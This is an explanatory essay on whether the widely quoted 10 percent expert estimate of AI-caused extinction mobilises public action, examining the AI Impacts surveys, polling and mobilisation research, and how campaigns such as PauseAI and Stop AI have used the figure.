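# Do Appeals to a 10 Percent Chance of Extinction Mobilise Public Support?

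## What the question asks, and how mobilisation is measured

The 10 percent claim is that experts in artificial intelligence (AI) see about a one-in-ten chance that the technology will kill every human. It has several versions. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI, has estimated 10 to 20 percent, and in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds above 10 percent within a decade, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). In a press release from the campaign group PauseAI (2026), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said most experts think the chance of extinction is between 10 and 50 percent if companies succeed in building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. People in the field call such a personal estimate a p(doom). Many of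 them include catastrophes comparable to extinction in it, whereas extinction risk in the strict sense is the probability that all humans die.

Campaigners who repeat the 10 percent figure hope it will alarm people into demanding a pause or strict regulation. On one view it can hardly fail to, since almost nobody would tolerate such odds from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor, as Axios put it. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It*, a book that calls for a halt to AI development, argues that even a 5 percent chance of killing everyone is cause for extreme alarm and more than enough to justify shutting down the field.

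The opposite expectation is that nobody will protest over a probability. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) defended a version of this view in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, although they take the danger seriously and want the public to act on it. They observed that prominent people had warned of extinction for three years and no mass movement had followed. They concluded that a diffuse, long-term threat without personal stakes does not mobilise people.

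These two expectations conflict less than they seem to. A passenger who learns that a plane has a one-in-ten chance of crashing can refuse to board, a small sacrifice that completely removes the danger to that passenger. Someone who objects to the same odds from AI remains exposed to them, and can lower them only by joining with many others, which requires some sacrifice and may not work. The plane comparison is therefore good evidence that people would call the risk unacceptable, but weak evidence about what they would do next.

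### From hearing the number to acting on it

Several steps separate hearing the 10 percent figure from turning up at a demonstration. A person has to notice the figure and then believe it, or at least not dismiss it as hype. The next step is concern, which is how worried a person says they are about a risk. Policy support is agreement with a specific measure, such as a pause in AI development or a licensing rule. Salience is how high the issue ranks among the problems a person thinks important. Mobilisation is action that takes some personal sacrifice, such as protesting, donating, contacting a representative or changing a vote.

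Concern is easy to confuse with salience, but people can be sincerely worried about a problem and rarely think about it. Trippenbach and colleagues noted that in various polls around 60 percent of people say they are concerned about humans losing control of AI. Yet when the same team asked people in five countries to rank problems, AI came below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

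An invented example shows how a chain of steps shrinks a large audience. Suppose the 10 percent claim appears on the screens of a million people, and the following shares of those who reach each step pass it.

| Step | Share who pass it | People remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the claim | 60% | 600,000 |
| Believe it | 60% | 360,000 |
| Feel concern | 70% | 252,000 |
| Support a pause | 80% | 201,600 |
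| Rank AI among the top problems | 10% | 20,160 |
| Act | 5% | 1,008 |

Multiplying the six shares gives about 0.1 percent. Nobody in this example is unusually apathetic, and majorities pass each of the first four steps, but only one person in a thousand acts. The arithmetic also indicates where a campaign has room to grow. If every one of the million noticed, believed, worried and supported a pause, and the last two shares stayed as they are, 5,000 people would act. Raising salience from 10 to 50 percent would produce almost exactly the same turnout without changing a single mind about AI. (The shares have to be conditional, each one a fraction of the people who passed the step before. Figures for the whole population, such as 60 percent concerned and 48 percent in favour of a pause, overlap and cannot simply go into the product.)

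The drop from support to participation is this large in real movements too. *Micromobilization*, a textbook chapter on how people come to join movements, describes Klandermans and Oegema's study of the Dutch peace movement in the 1980s. They found that 74 percent of their respondents opposed the deployment of cruise missiles in the Netherlands, but 4 percent joined a large demonstration against it. The chapter also reports that after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, residents formed a group to prevent a restart, and 13 percent of the residents who shared its goals took part. Among those who did not, 26 percent were unaware of the group and 18 percent cited family and personal preoccupations. Only 4 percent denied that the problem was serious, so a more frightening account of the danger would not have drawn most of them in.

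The share of people who act on their intentions varies widely. Oegema and Klandermans followed people who intended to sign a Dutch petition against the missiles. Within months, 18.2 percent changed their minds, and 14.8 percent of the rest never signed, so about 70 percent did. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and offered them real petitions on AI and automation. Almost 43 percent said they intended to sign, but about 3 percent did, or one in fourteen of those who intended to. In the Dutch case, people who intended to sign but didn't tended to have little contact with people who had signed. Battiston and colleagues' respondents came across the petition alone, as a link at the end of an online questionnaire. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest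 movements, calls the gap between worrying and taking part the "mobilization gap" in its funding proposal *How to mobilize people on AI risk*.

People do not always follow these steps in order. In a British randomised trial described in *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, participants who read an article about environmental protest became more likely to name the environment as a top problem and slightly more likely to support environmental policies, but showed no measurable change in concern about climate change or in intentions to act. Sometimes action comes first. Of 34 women activists whose interviews *Micromobilization* summarises, only 8 had joined on their own initiative, and most of those who credited a change of belief had changed their beliefs after meeting people in the movement. This matters a good deal for a slogan built on a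 number, which relies on belief coming first.

### Three questions inside one

"Does the 10 percent figure work?" combines three questions, and each needs its own comparison. The first is whether warnings of extinction move people at all, which researchers can test by comparing people who read such a warning with people who read none. The second is whether a number adds anything. To test that, researchers have to give two groups the same warning, with "a 10 percent chance" in one version and the danger described only in words in the other. The third is whether 10 percent does better or worse than 1 percent or 50 percent, which requires several groups to read texts that are identical except for the number.

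The two questions can easily have different answers. A warning that AI could kill everyone leaves readers to supply their own odds. Adding "10 percent" fixes the odds, which should alarm readers who had assumed a chance near zero and may reassure those who had feared something closer to even. The warning could therefore mobilise support even if adding the number had no effect on average, or reduced support. The usual slogan also includes the word "experts", so readers may be responding more to the authority behind the figure than to its size. An advocate who points to a worried audience has evidence only on the first question.

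### What each kind of study can show

A poll's result depends on who is asked and what the question is. In 2023, 70 percent of 1,001 US voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that about 40 percent of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same sentence a year later. Wording also changes answers. When the polling firm Data for Progress described a bill that would pause advanced AI until a regulator had set rules and would ban superintelligence, 68 percent of more than 1,300 likely voters backed it, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 48 percent of 2,064 US adults surveyed in mid-September 2026 wanted a pause. The Data for Progress result came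 out one day after a researcher's resignation post set off that month's viral warnings, and interviewing for the other survey began four days later. The 20-point difference is far more likely to come from wording and sample than from a fall in support while millions of people were reading that AI might kill them.

When pollsters repeat the same question over the years, changes in wording can't explain changes in the answers. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that in 2023, 42 percent of American liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned that AI would cause the end of humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61 and 44 percent. Concern rose among liberals, but the trend doesn't show why. If the spread of expert estimates was the cause, one would still have to explain why it affected liberals but not conservatives.

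Survey experiments test whether a message changes people's answers. Researchers assign respondents at random to different messages and compare their answers, so a difference too large to be chance can be attributed to the message. The effect can depend on which outcome the researchers measure. Battiston and colleagues had respondents read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement about the economic effects of AI, or no statement. The balanced statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 4 points, but it and the optimistic statement lowered willingness to sign a petition by about 3 points. The statements dealt with jobs and productivity, so the result does not show how people respond to extinction warnings.

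A larger British project adds evidence of the same problem. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots argue for one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, in conversations with 14,779 adults. Signing rose by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. Across versions of the conversation, the effect on attitudes did not predict the effect on signing, but with only fifteen versions in one study and eight in the other, the analysis could have missed a moderate link. Two other results are stronger evidence. Conversations packed with facts about the issue were among the best at changing attitudes but the worst of eight strategies at producing signatures, though even they raised signing by 16 points. Attitudes also shifted mainly among people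 who had not supported the cause, while signing rose mainly among people who already did. A 10 percent estimate of extinction risk is also a fact about an issue. The pattern may not carry over to AI, but if it does, experiments that measure only attitudes will overstate how well the estimate mobilises support.

Survey experiments have two persistent weaknesses. They barely test whether people notice a message, because researchers pay respondents to attend to it, and campaigns lose much of their audience at that step. Action is also rare, which makes a message's effect on it hard to detect. Three percent of 11,418 people is about 340 signers across four groups, so a message would have to raise or lower signing by nearly a third for the difference to be distinguishable from chance. Many studies therefore ask people what they intend to do instead.

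In MaxDiff (maximum difference scaling), respondents choose between items instead of rating each one, since people tend to rate everything as important. Trippenbach and colleagues used it on 1,063 Americans. They wrote 18 messages, three for each of six themes, and showed each respondent 15 sets of four. Respondents picked the most and least compelling message in each set. These repeated choices produce a fine-grained ranking, in which jobs and children came out high and existential risk (the risk of extinction or of a similarly permanent loss of human control over the future) came last. The ranking is relative and has no zero point. A theme that raised petition signing by 6 points could still come last if the others raised it by 7 to 9, and one theme would come first even if none had any effect. Without a comparison group that read no message, the test can help a campaign choose between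 themes, but it cannot establish that existential risk fails to mobilise people. A theme's average over three messages also cannot isolate the effect of including a number.

Organisers often survey an audience before and after a talk, a film or a news event. The message may explain part of any rise in concern, but people at a lecture on a danger also chose to attend and know what answer the lecturer hopes for. Separating these influences requires a comparable group who did not attend. In national surveys, other events can also change opinion. When Hinton left Google in May 2023 to warn about AI, data centres were not yet a political issue (Fortune, 2026). By 2026 a backlash against them was already growing, so a stronger response to a later warning may be due more to public anger than to a better message.

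The closest measure of mobilisation is a count of people who acted, provided the action took some effort. Views and reposts only measure whether people noticed. Leach et al. (2025), in *Moral outrage predicts the virality of petitions for change on social media*, found that outraged posts about petitions spread further but were not associated with more signatures. Attendance at a march is better evidence. Organisers counted more than 300 people at the march PauseAI held with other groups in London in February 2026, but it is less clear what brought them. Attendees frequently named data centres and water use, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, and a PauseAI organiser estimated in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* that about half of those who join care much less about extinction than about other grievances against AI. Counts of different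 actions are also hard to compare. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the 300 marchers with more than 1,800 people who signed a petition against a single data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. But signing a petition takes much less time than marching, and the townspeople had a specific building to stop.

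## Where the 10 percent figure comes from

The main source of the 10 percent figure is a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California. Katja Grace, its lead researcher, ran them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, each time emailing people who had recently published at leading AI venues. In the first three surveys, the typical answer to most versions of the question was 5 percent. The 10 percent figure came from one version, and from counting how many people answered 10 percent or more. The typical answer to the general question first reached 10 percent in the latest survey, which AI Impacts published in September 2026.

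### What AI Impacts asked

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that the first two surveys went to authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine-learning conferences. In 2022, 738 people took part, roughly 17 percent of those invited. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey, which widened the pool to six venues and offered each participant $50. It reached 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15 percent. The 2016 rate was somewhat higher.

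In all three years, the researchers had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided a total probability of 100 percent among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2016 the median for "extremely bad" was 5 percent.

The 2022 survey also included more direct questions. One was about the probability of advances in AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another was about the probability of the same outcome resulting from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". In 2023 Grace and colleagues added a version of the first question limited to the next 100 years. Each respondent saw one of the direct questions, chosen at random.

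| Event | 2022: answers, median, mean | 2023: answers, median, mean |
|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run effect of machines that outperform humans at every task | 559; 5%; 14% | 2,704; 5%; 9% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI | 149; 5%; 15.7% | 1,321; 5%; 16.2% |
| Extinction or disempowerment because humans cannot control AI | 162; 10%; 20.5% | 661; 10%; 19.4% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI within 100 years | Not asked | 655; 5%; 14.4% |

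Two results from 2022 support the claim, later a campaign slogan, that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. The median answer to the question about humans failing to control AI was 10 percent, and 48 percent of respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 10 percent chance. In 2023, the share giving such outcomes at least a 10 percent chance fell to 37.8 percent. Across that year's four questions, the share answering 10 percent or more ranged from 37.8 to 51.4 percent, and only the question about control produced a majority.

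The researchers gave higher probabilities in answer to the control question than to the general question. This is odd, because losing control of AI is one of several ways in which AI could end or disempower humanity, so it can't be more probable than all of them together. Each person saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. Chance is unlikely to explain the 2023 gap of 3.2 points between the two means, which is about 2.7 times its standard error. Naming a cause may make a catastrophe easier to imagine. It is hard to say whether the control question raised the answers or the general question lowered them, but anyone who quotes only the control question has picked the most alarming of the available results.

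AI Impacts carried out the fourth survey in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), it invited 19,874 people and received 2,052 responses, a response rate of about 10 percent. Of these, 1,580 remained after the team removed people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general question was now 10 percent, and the mean was 18.3 percent. When the team pooled all three direct questions, 51 percent of 1,489 respondents gave at least 10 percent and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent. A campaigner who says that the typical AI researcher sees a 10 percent chance therefore has better evidence than in 2023, as long as the campaigner specifies a chance of "extinction or similarly severe disempowerment".

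### How one set of answers yields 5, 16 and "nearly half"

Suppose ten researchers give these answers, in percent: 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40, 80.

Three different summaries of the same ten answers are all accurate. The median is halfway between the fifth and sixth answers in the sorted list, which are both 5, so it is 5 percent. The mean is the sum divided by ten, or 163 / 10 = 16.3 percent. Four of the ten people said 10 percent or more, which a headline writer could loosely call nearly half.

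The mean is so much higher because two pessimists contribute 120 of the 163 points. If the person who said 80 had said 20, the mean would drop to 10.3, but the median and the share above the threshold would not change. Journalists have confused these measures. IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) called the 2023 survey's median of 5 percent an "average estimate", and IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* called it the mean, although the mean was more than three times as high.

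A median can jump when opinions have barely changed. If the two people who said 5 now say 10, the median doubles to 10 and the share who say at least 10 rises from four in ten to six in ten, but the mean only rises from 16.3 to 17.3. Something similar probably happened between the last two surveys, when the median for the general question doubled while the mean rose from 16.2 to 18.3. People like round numbers, and when many answer 5 or 10, a small shift can move the median from 5 to 10. The two samples also consisted largely of different people, and the second survey had a lower response rate.

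These figures summarise what people think about the chance of extinction and don't show that it is 10 percent. The ten invented answers would give the same median, mean and share whether the true chance was 1 percent or 60 percent. A weather forecaster's "10 percent" can be checked, because it should rain on about one in ten of the days given that forecast, but there is no such record for human extinction. Averaging many guesses can still give an accurate estimate if the errors are independent and cancel out, but AI researchers read the same papers and hear the same arguments, so their errors may all be in the same direction.

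Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers. Kauk warns that the models' answers are not independent judgments and likely echo their training data, including published expert polls. A chatbot asked to check the 10 percent claim may therefore just repeat the survey result, which adds no new evidence.

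### Objections to the surveys, and Grace's replies

Because few people answered the control question, some readers have concluded that most respondents skipped it. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that her team showed each question to a random fraction of respondents to fit in more questions. On average, 96 percent of the people who saw a question answered it, and everyone who finished the 2023 survey was asked two questions about outcomes on the scale of extinction. Refusals therefore don't explain the small number. A random group of 162 is still fairly small, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points on a share near one half. But the median was the same among 661 people a year later, with a margin of about 4 points. The size of the group is therefore a weaker objection than the choice of that question over the others.

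Non-response is harder to dismiss. In 2023, 85 percent of the people contacted did not take part, and those who worry about AI may have been keener to do so. Grace's invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", which would have made it hard for people to opt in because of that worry. She adds that 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the last page, so few can have quit on seeing the word "extinction". She also looked separately at respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of machines smarter than humans. Their median was also 5 percent, and they have no obvious reason to spend a quarter of an hour promoting the danger.

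This is good evidence that enthusiasts did not produce the median of 5 percent. It is weaker evidence about the mean and the share of answers above 10 percent, because a minority of very worried participants can raise both without changing the median. Grace and colleagues found that people who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers. Some of the bias ran the other way, since researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond than others and gave higher estimates when they did. Grace and colleagues ran their checks on the 2023 data, but the median of 10 percent comes from a later survey with a lower response rate.

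A third objection is that people may not express small probabilities reliably. Karger and colleagues found in 2023 that college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. The low estimates came from people who had first seen the odds of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and who had to answer in the form "1 in X". If the same is true of AI researchers, those who answer "5 percent" may mean only "very unlikely".

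Grace doubts it. A person who thinks the chance is one in a million and feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, and many respondents gave figures well above 5. To her knowledge, only one study has found the effect. She adds that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject, and have presumably come across other unlikely events, do not give lower figures. Her reply makes a misunderstanding on that scale improbable, but it doesn't establish which way of asking reveals what people really believe, and she doesn't claim that it does.

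The 2023 survey itself shows a milder framing effect. The mean was 16.2 percent when researchers estimated extinction or disempowerment directly, but 9 percent for "extremely bad" outcomes when they had to divide 100 percent among five possibilities. One would expect the second figure to be higher, because that question told people to assume that machines would outperform humans at everything, and "extremely bad" can cover more than extinction or disempowerment. Having to leave room for good outcomes seems to have lowered the estimates. The medians were the same, so the difference matters most to people who quote the mean.

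The wording also causes a problem when others report the result. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes a run of headlines saying that researchers saw a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity, but the survey question also covers futures in which people survive and permanently lose control of their fate. Grace included disempowerment because she was interested in any outcome that effectively ends humanity's story, but she accepts that calling the result a "risk of extinction" can mislead. She also acknowledges that the answers do not show how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and that there is some evidence the share is low.

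Critics also doubt that AI researchers can forecast at all, and some survey results support them. In the combined 2023 forecast, machines had a 50 percent chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but did not reach the same chance of being able to take over every occupation until 2116, even though the two events are nearly the same. In December 2024 the dates were 2042 and 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, reports that experts have tended to place human-level AI some 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they were asked, though the evidence for this pattern is limited.

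Grace and colleagues largely agree that the forecasts are unreliable, and describe their participants as experts in AI rather than in forecasting. Grace still defends the survey. People used to claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, which would have been a good reason for the public to relax if it were true. Thousands of rough guesses are enough to refute that claim. She also argues that governments can't avoid guessing, because deciding to leave a technology alone depends on a guess about its dangers too. Both arguments hold even if every individual estimate is far off. They support taking the danger seriously and investigating it further, which Grace recommends over acting on the exact numbers.

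### Other estimates, other events

The estimate depends at least as much on who answers the question as on how it is worded. Before a public event at Harvard, the audience's mean answer to an adapted version of the AI Impacts question was 50.5 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. In February 2026, 59 leaders and researchers in AI safety and existential risk gave a median of 25 percent and a mean of 34 percent before a summit on the subject. They know the arguments well, but many chose their careers because they already thought the danger was large. The AI Impacts sample, by contrast, probably underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which it is drawn, as Portfolio notes.

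SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research filmed with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more, and called that absurdly high. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared it to a coin toss. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and says they are not a representative sample. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites a still higher, conditional estimate from Marcus Williams of OpenAI.

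Hinton's estimates have ranged from 10 to 20 percent, but he was more tentative in September 2026. In International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he calls a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", and adds that nobody knows how to estimate it. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports Hubinger's estimate, which covers the same event and period.

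| Who | Event | Period or condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No period | Median 10% |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Before 2100 | Median 25% |
| Hinton, September 2026 | All humans killed | Within a decade | 10% "not unreasonable" |
| Irving | Extinction | No period | About 50% |
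| Williams | Extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |

The first and third rows both contain a 10, but their claims are very different. If a 10 percent risk recurred every decade, which Hinton does not suggest, the chance of extinction by 2100 would be about 54 percent. The 10 percent in the survey of researchers covers all future time and includes disempowerment. A campaigner who combines the survey's number with Hinton's deadline makes a claim that the survey doesn't support.

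Two further expert studies are easy to confuse with these. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative consulted more than 270 specialists, who estimated a 10 percent chance of an event causing more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses within five years, unless developers add safeguards. A million deaths would be a terrible disaster, but it would leave more than 99.9 percent of humanity alive. The Forecasting Research Institute collects predictions from experts, experienced forecasters and the public and scores them over time. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* reports that in 2026 it asked its panel about an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10 percent of the world's population, so the 10 percent there is a death toll. In an earlier tournament on existential risks, experts and skilled forecasters did estimate the chance of extinction from AI by 2100. Even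 without the most extreme 5 percent of answers at either end, their estimates ranged from less than one in a million to 37 percent.

Results differ again when surveys ask people what worries them without mentioning extinction. Portfolio describes a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern in an open question. This is apparently the British study by O'Donovan and colleagues, which had a response rate of 4 percent and which Grace compares with her own. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each picked the three areas of AI risk that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 percent, followed by the centralisation of power and disinformation.

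These results are compatible with a median of 10 percent, because a person may think a catastrophe has a one-in-ten chance of happening eventually and still be more troubled by harms that are already here. Both attitudes appear in the AI Impacts survey of December 2024. When asked about the next thirty years, 83 percent of respondents said that AI helping to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 46 percent said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals.

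## How campaigns and protests have used the figure

A comparison with flying made the 10 percent estimate famous. In early 2023 Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, and Aza Raskin gave a talk called "The A.I. Dilemma". The two had founded the Center for Humane Technology, a group best known for criticising social media. According to a transcript from The Singju Post, they told the audience that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance "that humans go extinct from our inability to control AI". They then asked who would board a plane if half the engineers who built it gave a 10 percent chance of a crash.

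Harris and Raskin spent much of the talk on cloned voices, surveillance, software flaws and the race between companies to release products, rather than on extinction. They called a takeover by superintelligent AI a real concern but set it aside. The figure got the audience's attention for an argument about the AI of 2023, but it soon spread without that argument. In a television interview that March, Raskin put the plane comparison to the NBC news anchor Lester Holt, who answered, "Leave me at the gate!"

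### From survey answer to slogan

The historian Yuval Noah Harari joined the two for a New York Times essay, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023). It opened with the plane and attributed the estimate to half of "over 700 top academics and researchers". By May the claim was common enough for Mathias Sundin, a Swedish writer optimistic about technology, to attack it. Sundin (2023), in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, credited Harris's talk with much of the claim's spread and quoted another version, again worded slightly differently, from a Time article by the physicist Max Tegmark.

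| Version | Who gave at least 10 percent | What the 10 percent was for |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | 81 of 162 conference authors | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, because humans cannot control AI |
| "The A.I. Dilemma" | Half of AI researchers | Extinction, because humans cannot control AI |
| New York Times essay | Half of more than 700 academics and researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment from future AI systems |
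| Tegmark in Time | Half of AI researchers | Extinction |
| The plane | Half the engineers who built it | A crash that kills everyone on board |

Harris and Raskin left out disempowerment in the talk. In their essay with Harari, they included it but left out the failure to control AI, so readers would have taken the result for an answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment. The median answer to that question was 5 percent, so fewer than half of the people who answered it can have said 10 percent or more. The essay's figure of 700 was also the number of people who took part in the whole survey, and most of them never saw the question about control.

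In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) explains that she added the two direct questions because "extremely bad" seemed ambiguous in retrospect. She summarised the answers as a p(doom) of 5 to 10 percent. This gave readers of her post a fair short version, and the campaigners used the upper end of that range.

Critics questioned the survey's sample. Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* objected to presenting 81 people, some of them students, as half of a field of hundreds of thousands. Sundin calculated a response rate of 4 percent by dividing the 162 answers by the 4,271 invitations, which wrongly assumes that everyone invited had seen the question. But the phrase "half of AI researchers" does leave out the people who did not respond. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her own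 invitation to a later round. She told Scientific American that such surveys may attract more junior people, who have less email. If she is right, many of the researchers likened to "engineers" in the comparison are early in their careers.

Sundin makes a better point about the survey answers that nobody turned into a slogan. Of the 559 people who divided 100 percent among five possible outcomes, 50 gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 50 percent chance, but 110 gave "extremely good" ones at least that much. A quarter of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero, according to AI Impacts. It would be accurate to report that twice as many researchers lean towards paradise as towards catastrophe, and Sundin jokingly offers a similar headline. The plane analogy leaves out the extremely good outcomes because the best a passenger can hope for is to arrive.

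### The argument inside the comparison

In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge and Bonn, sets out the reasoning implicit in the plane comparison. He starts from the risk-management rule that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Human extinction is about as disastrous as a failure can be, and many people who know the technology do not think it improbable, so nobody can safely ignore the risk. Price complains that the rule lacks a catchy phrase like "Correlation is not causation", and offers his title as one.

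Price also estimates how low the risk should be. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1-in-100,000 risk of losing a space shuttle, which carried a handful of people, though the physicist Richard Feynman found that the agency's engineers put the risk nearer 1 in 100. For a technology that could kill everyone, Price suggests starting from commercial aviation. With some 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the risk is about one in 10 million per flight. He treats that as a very crude upper limit on what would be acceptable for AI.

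Ten percent is a million times higher than Price's limit, so the dispute over the exact survey result hardly matters to the argument. Even if one takes the median of 5 percent instead and assumes that researchers overstate the danger a thousandfold, the risk would be 1 in 20,000, still 500 times the limit. Choosing the most alarming question therefore did not strengthen the campaigners' argument, and it gave their critics an easy error to point out.

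Price answers two objections. The first is that there are no objective probabilities for AI of the kind engineers use. He replies that the shuttle had no large statistical trials behind it either, and that people who have to choose must work with rough expert judgments, since doing nothing is also a choice. The second is "Pascal's mugging", the worry that if tiny probabilities count, anyone can block anything by describing a big enough disaster. Price replies that the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny. This reply depends on the survey, but only to show that the probability is clearly not negligible. It would be much weaker if the researchers who said 5 percent really meant one in a million, which Grace doubts.

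Price's conclusion is also more modest than the campaigners'. Replying to a 2023 editorial in Nature that dismissed talk of AI doomsday, he argues that the burden of proof lies with people who want to set the danger aside. He recommends that those who study present harms and those who study future ones work together, but he does not ask for a pause. To move from taking the danger seriously to calling for a stop, one has to compare the danger with the downsides of stopping. The principle alone can't settle that comparison, because a six-month delay and a permanent ban have very different downsides.

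### How well the plane fits

Unlike people facing risks from AI, plane passengers can choose not to fly. They also know what a crash is and roughly how rare crashes are, so anyone told that a plane has a 10 percent chance of crashing knows that something is badly wrong with it. There is no established failure rate for new kinds of intelligence, so the same number for AI may sound high to one listener and low to another. Comparing AI to a plane gives listeners a benchmark, which is probably why the comparison works so well in conversation. It also makes the AI estimate seem to rest on the same sort of evidence as an accident rate.

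Comparing AI researchers to engineers is also a problem. Price describes the Challenger disaster of 1986, in which Roger Boisjoly and his fellow engineers warned that seals in the shuttle's booster rockets could fail in the cold. Managers overruled them the night before the launch, and seven people died. Those engineers knew the parts they were worried about. Price concedes that AI researchers have a less direct connection with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that match or exceed human abilities across a wide range of tasks, because nobody is about to launch it. Sundin argues more harshly that there is no plane or blueprint for one, so the survey was like asking the Wright brothers in 1903 about the safety of a jumbo jet.

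This takes away much of the engineers' authority, but it isn't reassuring. The Wright brothers could not have certified a jumbo jet as safe either, and under Price's principle ignorance is a reason for caution. A newer version of the comparison partly avoids Sundin's objection. In September 2026 Axios imagined Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. In this version the dangerous plane, like the dangerous AI, has not been built yet. But the passenger has no reason to get off today's flight, so the comparison doesn't produce Holt's instant refusal. Someone who finds a chatbot useful and hears that a later system might kill everyone is in a similar position.

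### A number, a certainty or neither

The protest group Stop AI, which blockades the offices of AI companies, used a higher figure. In October 2024 it announced a sit-in at the entrance to OpenAI's San Francisco office and claimed that experts in polls gave AGI a "14-30%" chance of causing human extinction. One of the group's organisers then explained publicly that the 14 came from an AI Impacts survey and the 30 from a much smaller survey with a self-selection problem. He said that the two did not belong in one range. The 14 was apparently the mean answer to the 2023 question about the next 100 years, while the 30 was a median. Using medians for both would have given a range of 5 to 30 percent.

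In the same announcement, Stop AI put the real probability above 99 percent, arguing that nobody can prove such a system safe. A sympathetic reader warned that people would check expert opinion, find that only a fringe agrees, and dismiss the group as cranks. The two claims do undermine each other, because citing the polled experts for the 14 percent figure treats their judgment as credible, and that judgment contradicts the 99 percent figure.

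PauseAI has mostly kept its numbers for reference pages and the press. Its website has a list of p(doom) values and a page of quotations, and its press release for the London march in February 2026 included Stuart Russell's range of 10 to 50 percent. Russell compared this to playing Russian roulette with everyone on the planet. One bullet in a six-chamber revolver is a 17 percent chance, so the image fits his range, and people can understand it without statistics. In its invitation to the march, PauseAI referred to scientists who warn of "a serious risk" of extinction. AI Productivity's *Hundreds March Through London's AI Tech Hub in Organized Anti-AI Protest* quotes three placards, "Pause before there's cause," "EXTINCTION=BAD" and "Demis the Menace", the last a reference to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. None of the three has a number, but they are a tiny sample from a march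 of several hundred people.

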